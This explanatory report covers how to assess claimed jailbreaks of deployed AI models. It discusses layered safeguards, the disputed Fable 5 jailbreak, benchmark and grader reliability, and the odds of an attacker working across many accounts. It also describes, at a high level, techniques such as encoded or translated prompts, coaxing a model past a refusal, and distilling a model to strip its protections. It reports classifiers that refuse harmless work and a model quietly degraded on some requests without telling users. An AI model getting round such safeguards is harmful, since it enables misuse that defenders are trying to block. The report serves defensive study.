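# Assessing Reported Jailbreaks of Deployed AI Models

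## What are a deployed model's safeguards, and what is a jailbreak?

A large language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text and code, to reply to whatever a person types. A company deploys a model by opening it to customers through an app or an interface that lets other software send it requests. The company also adds safeguards to stop people from using the model for serious harm. They range from the way the company trains the model to the closing of a customer's account. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past these safeguards.

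Developers worry most about cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for a family of three models, all three reach the company's "High" threshold in both areas. In cybersecurity, a model reaches that threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to running attacks at scale.

A model's safeguards are separate from its abilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model in two forms. Fable, the form for general use, has extra safeguards that keep it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Someone who jailbreaks Fable gains access to abilities the model already had.

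### One request, from start to finish

Suppose a customer asks a model for a program that would tamper with a water plant's pumps. The first safeguard is the model itself, which its developer has trained to decline such requests. This training usually works. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, responded safely to 94.3% of a set of severe biology prompts, which OpenAI drew partly from earlier attempts to break its models.

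The next layer is safety classifiers, separate automated systems that inspect the request, the answer or the model's internal activity and block what looks harmful. OpenAI runs two in sequence on every conversation. A fast one picks out messages about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, then a slower one determines whether the answer falls into a forbidden category. On the two larger GPT-5.6 models, a further classifier monitors the model's internal activity as it writes and can pause the reply partway through for a check. When a request triggers the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, the customer sees a notice and a less capable model takes over, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. As a safety margin, Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless.

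If the customer keeps trying, OpenAI may review the account, first automatically and sometimes by hand, and then restrict or ban it. The company also loosens some blocks for security researchers and life-science organisations whose identity and purpose it has checked. Finally, developers search past conversations for patterns of misuse that would not be visible in any single message. For GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI kept the same broad combination of trained refusals, classifiers, and detection after the fact.

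Engineers call this a layered defence, or defence in depth. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) argues that if one layer fails, others may still prevent the harm, limit its consequences or alert staff. Another reason for using layers is particular to AI misuse. OpenAI estimates that meaningful help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. An attacker who needs a new trick for each exchange will make slow progress and leave a long record of attempts, while one with a single trick that works every time is much better placed. Much of the vocabulary of jailbreaks exists to distinguish these two cases.

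### What counts as a jailbreak

Microsoft defines a jailbreak as a technique that causes an AI system's safeguards to fail, according to *Explained*, Kumari's November 2026 article for Business Standard. This definition is very broad and doesn't specify which safeguards. In the section of its system card on jailbreak tests, OpenAI uses the term for prompts that get around the model's refusal training, and it runs those tests without the full set of safeguards that protect the live product. A success in these tests shows that the refusal training failed, but the other safeguards might have blocked the same prompt in the app.

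Anthropic has used a stricter test. In June 2026 a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots of Fable 5 apparently giving useful information on explosives and other sensitive topics. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems, because a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help. Developers have an interest in a definition that counts fewer jailbreaks. Still, it is fair to ask what the person obtained in any claimed jailbreak, and a screenshot often isn't enough to tell.

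A narrow jailbreak unblocks only one behaviour. For example, it might get a model to find flaws in one piece of software but fail on everything else. A universal jailbreak is a reusable technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain such as cybersecurity. Davies's talk *State of Jailbreaks* describes the attacks that his team at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, a government body) carries out on new models. He compares a universal jailbreak to a recipe because it repeatedly yields accurate, harmful information over the many exchanges that a dangerous project needs. He contrasts this with getting a model to make one toxic remark.

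Organisations differ on how many requests a jailbreak must work on to count as universal. The research nonprofit FAR.AI, in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), sets the threshold at more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. In an earlier test of its classifiers, Anthropic gave participants ten forbidden questions and recognised a universal jailbreak only if the model answered all ten in detail. A technique that got detailed answers to eight of those ten would meet FAR.AI's threshold but not Anthropic's. OpenAI asked its outside testers for forbidden answers on "multiple examples", a much looser condition, but used that as a first filter and then tried the technique on long, multi-step hacking tasks. A report of a universal jailbreak is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the threshold, and counts from different studies cannot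 readily be compared.

### What is not a jailbreak

News stories about jailbreaks also cover several other problems that need different remedies. The most similar is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads, turning the model against its own user or operator. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate has hidden an instruction in a CV for the model to approve it for interview. The recruiter, who is the model's user, is the victim of this attack, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker.

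The terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" are not used consistently. OpenAI speaks of "direct" prompt injection when a user tries to override the instructions of the company or of the business running the service, which many people would call a jailbreak. When testers measure hidden instructions separately, the results differ widely between models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives December 2026 figures from the testing company Gray Swan, in which prompt injections compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time and an open model from Nvidia 94.3% of the time.

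A leaked system prompt, the instructions a developer gives the model before any conversation, is less serious than a jailbreak. Pliny the Liberator published what was allegedly Fable 5's system prompt along with the screenshots, and the two together can look like one larger breach. In its July 2026 account of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, Anthropic says such leaks are out of scope and points out that it publishes these prompts itself.

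A jailbroken chatbot has produced text that its developer wanted it to withhold. As Kumari notes, this does not in itself mean that anyone has hacked the company or stolen data. A conventional software flaw, by contrast, lets an attacker make a computer do something that its program should never allow, such as hand over a database. The distinction is less clear when the model can take actions. If a business has connected it to customer records or other software, a person who manipulates the model may reach those too.

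The last case is open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that training produced, for anyone to download. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model until it no longer refuses. In Davies's experience there has been much less progress against attackers with this kind of access, because they can remove any guardrail. They don't need a clever prompt, and because they run the model on their own machines, the developer has no account to ban or log to read. People can also copy a closed model's abilities without its safeguards. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes how someone can use a model's answers, without permission, to train a second model that gains much of the first one's skill but none of its protections.

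### Why jailbreaks persist

Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks, and OpenAI thinks it likely that universal jailbreaks exist for every model. Models are hard to secure partly because they must interpret any sentence, whereas a conventional program accepts a limited range of inputs. People can put the same request in endlessly many ways, so David C warns against filters that look for known bad phrases. The model's replies also vary, so a prompt that fails once may succeed on another attempt.

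David C's main argument is more fundamental, though it fits prompt injection better than jailbreaks. He compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Programmers prevent it with queries that mark whatever the visitor types as data, so that the database can never execute it. A language model has no such division, because it predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far, instructions and data alike. Jailbreaks are arguably harder to prevent. Even a perfect separation of data from instructions would not stop them, because the attacker is the user, whose instructions the model is meant to follow.

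Some capabilities are also dual use, meaning that they serve both defenders and attackers. A security team scanning its own code for weaknesses needs the same capability as an attacker scanning someone else's. Anthropic observes that the two differ in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. The wording of a request rarely proves either. The company sorts cyber requests into four classes: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. The sorting depends partly on what other models can do. Anthropic aims to block Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find, and is much more relaxed about flaws they can find, so what it blocks will change as those models improve.

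Developers could make a model refuse more requests, but it would then turn away more legitimate users. In OpenAI's biology tests, the earlier GPT-5.4 Thinking handled 96.1% of severe prompts safely, compared with 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. However, it also refused about 30% of the harmless prompts, while Sol refused about 1%.

Safeguards are also harder to repair than ordinary software, where a programmer can often fix a bug by correcting the faulty line. A model's refusal is a learned tendency with no single line behind it, and a classifier's verdict is an estimate, so more training only makes bad outcomes rarer. After Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

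OpenAI's experience with GPT-5.6 shows that fixing one jailbreak may be little evidence that a model will resist the next. OpenAI used a very large amount of computing power to search for universal jailbreaks automatically. With the best one it found, the model solved 10.0% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark while all the safeguards were running. After OpenAI worked further on the safeguards, the same jailbreak solved none. Yet UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks in every round of its own testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the specific ones it was told about, but UK AISI expects more testing to turn up similar ones. UK AISI's testers could see the safety monitor's reasoning and the classifiers' verdicts, which a real attacker cannot, so an outsider would probably need longer, but that access gives less reason to doubt that similar jailbreaks remain.

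A newer model is not always more resistant to jailbreaks either. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. Two months later, the company saw jailbreak resistance slip with GPT-6.2 and had to adjust where the models refuse, according to a passage of its system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Developers can make models harder to jailbreak. Davies's team needed about ten minutes to break one model and over seven hours to break another released six months later, but at the time of his talk the team had broken every model it had tried.

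### Who wants to know what

If jailbreaks will keep appearing, it matters how developers respond when someone reports one. The finder, typically an outside researcher, wants to know whether the developer accepts the finding and when it will act. Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for many of the large developers before release. Even with those contacts, he writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, companies listen but dispute the severity, set their own timetable and do not guarantee any action.

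The developer has to determine whether it can reproduce the result and how urgent it is. In the Amazon case, Anthropic also checked whether weaker models could do the same things, since a jailbreak helps an attacker little if it yields only what other tools already offer.

A reported jailbreak also matters to other developers, because the same technique may work on their models. In July 2026, FAR.AI tested four leading models with attacks built from more than 60 publicly documented techniques. It found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for two of them, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker blocked by one company's model can try another's, so a company that hears only about its own model's failures misses useful information.

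Governments may have to decide whether a reported jailbreak is dangerous enough to justify stepping in before anyone agrees on how severe it is. When US officials heard of the Fable 5 jailbreak, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model. Two weeks later, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote that the jailbreak's exact severity was still in dispute. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since drafted a common rating scale, but Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that the forum advises against relying on the scale yet.

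Users mostly learn of this through its effects. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 for everyone, and customers who regained access in July found it somewhat more likely to refuse ordinary debugging requests. Users have practical reasons to ask how long a restriction will last and which legitimate work it will affect. A business that has connected a model to its own records also has reason to ask what the model could access if someone manipulated it.

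## When has a safeguard failed in real use?

A report that someone has "broken" a model's safeguards may refer to any of four events. The model may have produced something its developer's policy forbids. An attacker may have got past one safeguard while others remained in place. The complete product, with every safeguard running, may have given someone dangerous help. Or someone may have used that help to cause harm. People often present evidence of one of these events as proof of a more serious one.

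A model can violate policy without anyone attacking it. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 of its ChatGPT replies would violate the company's harassment policy. Those replies are failures, but they occur in ordinary use and have little to do with cyberattacks or weapons.

Attackers also get past single layers fairly often, and developers build layered defences to tolerate this. OpenAI tested its monitoring system on a deliberately difficult set of high-risk examples, and the system flagged 94.8% of the biology examples and 80.6% of the cybersecurity examples. A request the monitor missed would still have to get past the model's own training. In both fields, OpenAI is less concerned about a single reply slipping past one layer, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help.

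A tester has to attack the live product or a faithful copy of it to show that the whole system gave dangerous help. The answers must also help someone do harm that they could not easily have done otherwise. The universal jailbreaks that UK AISI found in GPT-5.6 come close to meeting this standard because they worked throughout long hacking tasks, but the testers had information that a real attacker lacks.

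Harm requires more than a successful jailbreak. OpenAI's threat model covers attacks such as intrusions into industrial control systems and multi-billion-dollar bank thefts. The groups that might attempt them are short of skills, staff time, hardware and money, and a model may ease one of these shortages without removing the rest. A model's answers alone don't show whether anyone has used them.

### The safety margin

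A safety classifier blocks requests past a chosen point between clearly harmless and clearly harmful. If that point were exactly where harm begins, any small error toward leniency would let a harmful request through. Anthropic therefore sets it well over on the harmless side, so that a request must look very clearly safe to get an answer. The probably harmless requests that are blocked as a result make up the safety margin. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that the extra refusals would frustrate users.

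In cybersecurity, the margin overlaps considerably with one of the four categories into which Anthropic sorts requests, low-risk dual use.

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intends for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, developing malware | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, writing code that exploits a flaw, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block until it can better limit access to people it trusts |
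| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, installing security updates, taking malware apart to study it | Allow; any block is probably a mistake |

Two parties can agree on what a model did and still disagree about whether its safeguards failed. Suppose a tester finds a wording that gets Fable 5 to look for a flaw that older models find easily, a request its classifier normally blocks. Under Microsoft's broad definition, a safeguard has failed and the result is a jailbreak. Anthropic blocks such requests only out of caution, so it calls the result a minor jailbreak. It distinguishes minor jailbreaks from narrow harmful ones, which unblock a specific dangerous behaviour, and from universal ones. Anthropic classed the Amazon report of June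 2026 as minor. In the same month, it denied that a hacker's much-publicised jailbreak was real, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

Researchers who grade answers disagree in similar ways. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that automated graders use different definitions of success, so one may count an answer that another rejects. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) measured a 96.0% success rate for one group of translation-based attacks with a grader that only looked for refusal phrases. The rate was 2.7% with a grader that assessed how specific and convincing the answers were. They also read 50 final answers from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

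*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) scores each answer twice, from 0 to 2. One score measures how far the answer treats the harmful act as acceptable, and the other how far it helps someone carry it out. For most kinds of harm, a 2 on either scale makes the answer a violation. An answer that condemns an assault but explains how to commit it is therefore a violation. So is one that endorses the assault without giving any useful information, though it would not meet Anthropic's requirement of meaningful help.

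### The developer draws the line

The safety margin is a flawed standard because Anthropic uses it to judge itself. Anthropic wrote the categories, decides how wide the margin is, and runs the tests that compare Fable 5 with other models. The opinion that all the Fable 5 jailbreaks known by the end of June were minor is also Anthropic's. It published the detailed list of categories in July 2026, after the disputes that the list might have helped settle.

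The extra requests that a wider margin takes in are probably harmless, so widening it doesn't in itself excuse anything. The boundary where real harm begins matters more, and Anthropic can move that too. It says it may add items to the prohibited category or remove them, and the category already includes some techniques that defenders use regularly. Since the boundary for finding software flaws depends on what other models can do, the verdict on a reported jailbreak may rest on Anthropic's own comparisons. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a later change that made the biology classifiers block many fewer harmless requests than at launch. A prompt that counted as a bypass at launch could now be ordinary use, even though the answer is as dangerous as before.

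Minor jailbreaks also matter for a technical reason. Even a jailbreak that reaches only the margin shows that rewording a request can change the classifier's output. Until someone tests the same technique on a prohibited request, the minor examples in a report are weak evidence that the technique itself is minor.

Still, there is a good argument for Anthropic's approach. If every answer from inside the margin counted as a serious failure, a developer could improve its record by blocking less, without making anyone safer. Outsiders can also use the published list to classify a finding themselves and challenge the company's verdict. According to Anthropic, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the June changes and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

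A standard that no single developer controls would be better. Maple and colleagues use one from a working group with members from many organisations. However, none of its twelve hazard categories, which include violent crime, weapons and privacy, is specifically for hacking, so it is not much help with the disputes over Fable 5.

### How tests differ from live use

Most published figures on jailbreaks come from tests, and an attacker on the live product would face different conditions, some of them harder. For example, OpenAI's jailbreak evaluation for GPT-5.6 leaves out the production classifiers. It simulates attackers who probe, adapt and escalate over a whole conversation, and the score reflects the worst case. When the simulated attacker has a large budget, the model and the automated grader must both work correctly in every scenario, so a single failure by either can lower the score.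 OpenAI treats these results as directional.

Missing safeguards can greatly change a jailbreak's success rate. One universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol scored 10.0% on a hacking benchmark, then zero after OpenAI strengthened its safeguards. With blocking switched off, it scored 83.0%, almost the same as the model without any jailbreak (83.6%), so the technique evidently reduced the model's skill very little. All three of the jailbreak's success rates are accurate, even though they describe the same technique on the same model.

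Other differences make the tester's job harder. In the MLCommons benchmark, each model receives a single message with no prior conversation, and nobody revises the prompt after a refusal, whereas a live attacker can read the refusal and try something else.

Tests also rarely include consequences. A researcher can send the same request hundreds of times, while an OpenAI customer who did so might lose the account. Because some of these differences make benchmark scores too high and others make them too low, no standard adjustment can convert a score into a success rate for the live product.

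### The AILuminate jailbreak benchmark

MLCommons, a consortium that develops shared tests for AI systems, released a first version of its jailbreak benchmark in October 2025. In *AILuminate Security*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) gave 39 open-weight models 1,200 hazardous prompts from an existing safety test, then gave them the same prompts rewritten with publicly known jailbreak techniques. One automated judge graded both sets of answers. The share of safe answers fell from 79.9% to 60.1%, a difference the researchers call the resilience gap. Under attack, 35 of the 39 models received a lower grade on a five-step scale, and six of them fell two steps. According to MLCommons, none of the models scored as well under attack as on the ordinary test.

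Because the underlying requests and the judge stayed the same, the comparison is good evidence that a model's behaviour with plain requests is a poor guide to its behaviour under attack. In the 2026 version of the benchmark, plain requests about violent crime drew unsafe answers 1.6% of the time across eight models, the lowest rate of any category, but the rate under attack was 16.7%. For weapons capable of mass harm, the rate rose from 3.7% to 17.9%.

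Neither version can show how often someone would succeed against a commercial product with its classifiers running. The models were all open-weight, and Maple and colleagues expect systems with added safeguards to do better. Goel and colleagues also say that their grades do not assess risk, since an attacker needs to succeed only once. Their average gives every technique equal weight, so weak techniques that a real attacker would not use lower it. All but one of the techniques cut at least one model's share of safe answers by more than 30 percentage points, which is probably a better guide to what a selective attacker could do than the overall drop of about 20.

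The 2026 results are harder to interpret. The overall rate of unsafe answers rose from 11.1% to 18.7% under attack, a much smaller increase than in 2025, but this isn't evidence that models have become safer because the models, prompts, attacks and judge had all changed. Three of the larger models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell whether these models recognised the attacks or failed to understand the rewritten prompts, or whether the judge failed to understand their answers.

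The judge also made errors. On a set of answers that people had graded, it passed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. If it had flagged 37.9% of safe answers throughout the benchmark, the overall unsafe rate would have been at least 37.9%, but the reported rate under attack is half that. These error rates therefore can't hold for the whole benchmark and can't be used to correct the headline figures. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise and put more trust in the relative grades.

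### Simulating a deployment

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes OpenAI's method for using ordinary conversations to forecast how often a new model will behave badly. Staff take recent conversations between users and an existing model, remove identifying details, and delete the model's last reply. The new model then writes its own reply, and automated graders check it for some 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as forbidden sexual content or lying about the use of tools. The share of bad replies is the forecast, which OpenAI can compare with real traffic after the release.

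*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports tests of a forecasting method on about 1.3 million conversations. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, the forecast might have been 15 or about 7. The method did best where behaviour changed substantially between models. In those cases it predicted the direction of change 12 times out of 13, compared with 7 out of 13 for OpenAI's usual tests with difficult prompts. Over all 20 behaviours of GPT-5.4, however, it did no better than assuming that nothing would change. Its worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

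This method produced the estimate of 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 replies. It measures ordinary policy breaches best and is much less suited to jailbreaks. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages, a rate that would still mean 5,000 failures on a service that handled a billion messages. A few successful attacks on a dangerous subject could also matter more than thousands of rude replies.

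The sample also leaves out traffic where an attacker might well be working. Williams and colleagues excluded OpenAI's coding product, software that connects to the models directly, conversations with file attachments, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for model improvement. Since the new model writes only one reply in each conversation, the simulation can't show how a person might change tactics after a refusal. Old conversations also don't contain tricks that people invent only after the new model is out. OpenAI presents the method as a complement to red-teaming, not a replacement.

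The two kinds of test can give very different figures. An unsafe rate of 18.7% in the MLCommons benchmark is about 2,000 times the 0.0086% that OpenAI forecast for harassment. Much of the difference arises because every prompt in the benchmark aims at something harmful, while almost none of the messages in ordinary traffic do.

### Repeated attempts and closed accounts

Even a perfectly measured success rate doesn't account for how many times an attacker can try. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, an old and small model, without any jailbreak. In their main test, the grader that assessed content found no successes. When they asked for 100 answers to each unchanged request, at ordinary settings, the same grader found at least one success for half of the requests. A single refusal was therefore weak evidence that this model would always refuse, though some of the 100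 answers were incoherent and newer models may behave differently.

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, all *K* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With a 1% chance per attempt, 200 attempts all fail with probability 0.99^200, or about 13%, so the attacker has about an 87% chance of getting at least one answer.

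Now suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a separate 5% chance that the provider closes the account, and that a success counts even if the same attempt leads to the closure. The probability that an attempt brings neither is 0.99 × 0.95, or 0.9405, which leaves a 0.0595 chance of a success, a closure or both. The account's overall chance of success is 0.01 ÷ 0.0595, or 16.8%, about 1 in 6. Being willing to make more attempts doesn't raise that chance, because the average account reaches a success or a closure after about 17 attempts.

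Using more accounts improves the attacker's odds. The chance that ten accounts all fail is 0.832^10, or about 16%, so the attacker succeeds 84% of the time. That is nearly as often as with 200 attempts and no risk of account closure. If a stricter provider had a 20% chance of closing the account at each attempt, the success rate with ten accounts would fall to 39%.

| Conditions, with a 1% chance of success per attempt | Chance of at least one success |
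|---|---|
| One attempt | 1% |
| 200 attempts, no closures | 87% |
| One account, 5% chance of closure per attempt | 17% |
| Ten accounts, 5% chance of closure per attempt | 84% |
| One account, 20% chance of closure per attempt | 5% |
| Ten accounts, 20% chance of closure per attempt | 39% |

The attack success rate is 1% in every row, but the attacker's chances depend at least as much on how quickly the provider notices and how hard it is to open another account. If the provider can link the ten accounts, for example through a shared payment card, it may close them all at once, and the attacker's chances fall back towards 1 in 6.

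Independence is also a strong assumption, and Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that it may not hold when attackers adapt or requests differ in difficulty. A technique with an average success rate of 1% might always work on one request in a hundred and never on the others, in which case 200 more attempts at a blocked request would all fail. An attacker who learns from each refusal may start at a 1% success rate and improve.

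A first success may not help an attacker much either. Suppose a hacking project needs 50 useful answers, and each attempt has a 1% chance of producing one and a 5% chance of getting the account closed. If the attacker can continue the project from a new account after each closure, it would take about 5,000 attempts and about 250 accounts. With a universal jailbreak that always worked and escaped detection, it would take 50 attempts and one account.

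## How can a reported jailbreak be checked?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and within two days the hacker Pliny the Liberator announced that he had jailbroken it. Anthropic denied that he had defeated its core safeguards. The public evidence was mostly screenshots, which couldn't show who was right.

A reported jailbreak can be checked in six steps. The checker establishes which model produced the answer, reproduces the answer on the live system, and repeats the attempt to measure how often it succeeds. An expert then judges whether the answer is correct and usable. Finally, the checker tries the technique on other requests and tests it again after the developer's fix. The order matters because the later checks take more work and are of little use if an earlier one fails.

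### The dispute over Fable 5

Pliny, who is anonymous, has spent years finding weaknesses in ChatGPT, Grok and earlier Claude models. According to Infobae's *Prometía mayor seguridad* (2026), which cites Time magazine, he began publishing his techniques after several companies ignored his private warnings. He says he wants to show that the risks exist before malicious people exploit them. He has also helped OpenAI strengthen its safeguards, so developers have reason to take his claims seriously.

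Anthropic gave SecurityWeek several reasons for rejecting this reported jailbreak. It said Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, a weakness of nearly all language models, and that this does not disable the classifiers, which run separately. It also said that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic said it had reviewed recent usage and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to produce dangerous content.

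Outsiders can check only part of this reply. A chemist could compare the screenshots with public sources, but Anthropic holds the records of which model wrote each answer. The usage review is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because a technique that gets past the classifiers might also get past the review. If Pliny did get Fable 5 to continue after refusing, the model's refusal training failed. That would be a jailbreak under the definition OpenAI uses for its tests, but not under Anthropic's.

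### Which model answered

Anthropic's statement that another model wrote some of the outputs is plausible because, at launch, its apps passed requests that Fable 5's safeguards blocked to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the apps show a notice and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. A screenshot that leaves out the notice and label could therefore show an answer from Opus in a conversation that began with Fable. Unless people check which model wrote the answer, they may blame Fable's safeguards for an answer to a request that those safeguards had blocked.

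Switching is off by default for customers who connect their own software to the model. If they turn it on, each response includes the name of the model that wrote it, and a marker shows where one model took over from another. But Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns that later requests in the same conversation can go straight to the weaker model for about an hour. Because Fable never declined those requests, the responses have no marker. A tester should therefore save the model name and usage record for every turn.

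Professional testers also had trouble with these switches between models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, reports that Anthropic's coding tool recorded the switches in a separate log. The testing company Vals AI measured Fable 5's accuracy on a graduate-level science exam as 93.18% when Opus could answer the questions Fable refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Testing software from UK AISI now handles the switches and records the classifiers' refusals.

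At launch, Fable 5 still answered some requests about developing advanced AI models, but Anthropic deliberately made it less effective on them without telling users. Anthropic estimated that this safeguard affected 0.03% of traffic. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic later apologised and decided to make the safeguard visible. Pliny's screenshots covered different topics, but the episode shows that a user who saw no notice was not always getting Fable's full abilities.

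The text of an answer is unlikely to show which model wrote it either. Anthropic plans to watermark its models' writing by leaving a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) says the pattern can show only that Claude was probably involved, so it would not distinguish Fable from Opus. The pattern is also weak in short passages, factual text and code, which are common in jailbreak screenshots.

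Anthropic had not confirmed that the system prompt Pliny published was genuine or complete, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. Even a genuine prompt would not show which model wrote the answers in the screenshots or that any classifier had failed.

### Reproducing the result and measuring a rate

Someone other than the finder should then send the same prompts to the live product in a new conversation. This guards against edited screenshots, mistakes in the finder's software, and results that hold only for a test version with some safeguards missing. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, criticise the field for concentrating on flaws in models and neglecting the larger systems in which people use them.

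Outsiders had very little time to test Pliny's reported jailbreak. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 on 12 June, three days after launch, and restored it on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier. A failed attempt in July would therefore be weak evidence of whether the technique had worked in June. Safeguards can also differ between platforms on the same day. When Anthropic updated its biology classifier in August, the change reached its own apps before it reached several cloud services. A report needs to give the date and platform as well as the model's name.

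Anthropic itself could check a report more easily because it required users of Fable 5 to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days. During that time, it could search for the original exchange. Each response sent to a customer's software also has an identifier, which would help Anthropic find the exchange.

A model's replies vary, so one failed attempt to reproduce a jailbreak is weak evidence that it doesn't work. If a technique works one time in ten, a developer would need 29 independent attempts to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. Reporting only successes can make a jailbreak seem more reliable than it is. Three screenshots might come from three attempts or from three thousand, so a report should also include the number of failures.

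### Is the answer correct and usable?

A fluent answer on a dangerous subject may still be wrong. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Jailbreak Tax* that even human graders find it difficult to judge, for example, a weapon design, because doing so takes so much expertise. An expert also needs something to compare the answer with, such as what the same model would produce without safeguards or what a person could find online. Anthropic made the second comparison when it said that Pliny's material was already public.

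In 2024, Souly and colleagues introduced StrongREJECT, a benchmark concerned with "empty" jailbreaks, which get past a refusal but produce little of use. According to Nikolić and colleagues, the benchmark tested jailbreaks on models that their makers had intentionally left without safety training. Souly and colleagues also applied jailbreak techniques to questions from a standard knowledge exam and found that performance fell. They still relied on a language model to grade the harmful answers.

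Nikolić and colleagues avoided that problem by using questions with known answers. They took 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity and 1,000 school mathematics problems, and made models refuse them. In some tests they did this with an instruction or extra training. In others they reworded the mathematics to mention bombs or drugs, so that the model's existing safety training made it refuse. They then applied eight jailbreaks and checked whether the answers were right. The "jailbreak tax" is the share of the original accuracy that a jailbreak costs, counting only questions that the model answered:

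jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) ÷ original accuracy

On the mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 70B was originally right 93.9% of the time. One jailbreak reduced that accuracy by 91%, which would leave the model right about 8% of the time. Other jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, so the loss came from particular techniques rather than the instruction that made the model refuse. How often a jailbreak got an answer was not clearly linked to how often the answer was correct. On the reworded problems, two techniques got Claude 3.5 Haiku to answer more than 99% of the time, yet accuracy fell by up to 26%.

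Despite these results, it is no longer safe to assume that jailbroken answers are usually poor. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models with five sets of science questions, mostly in biology. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting lost 7.7%. The jailbreak the researchers considered strongest reduced Opus's accuracy by only 2%.

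Nikolić and colleagues had found no such advantage for larger models. The two studies may disagree because they used different models and mostly different jailbreaks. Many of the 2026 jailbreaks disguised the question in a code, which the stronger models were better at reading. Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best score, as a determined attacker might. The losses they measured were larger on questions that needed more reasoning. In a preliminary test where the model had to take actions, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals lost 40%. A checker therefore can't assume that a jailbroken answer is wrong, or that a model that succeeds on exam questions can complete a long project.

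### Errors of automated judges

Experts can't read hundreds of thousands of answers, so most studies use an automated judge, either a classifier trained to recognise harmful text or a general language model with grading instructions. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared both kinds with human verdicts on 596 answers. The classifier caught 97.4% of the answers that people considered harmful, but about one in six of the answers it flagged was harmless. Three general models raised fewer false alarms in most cases but caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers. The measured jailbreak success rate on the same set of answers could be roughly ten times as high under one of these judges as under another.

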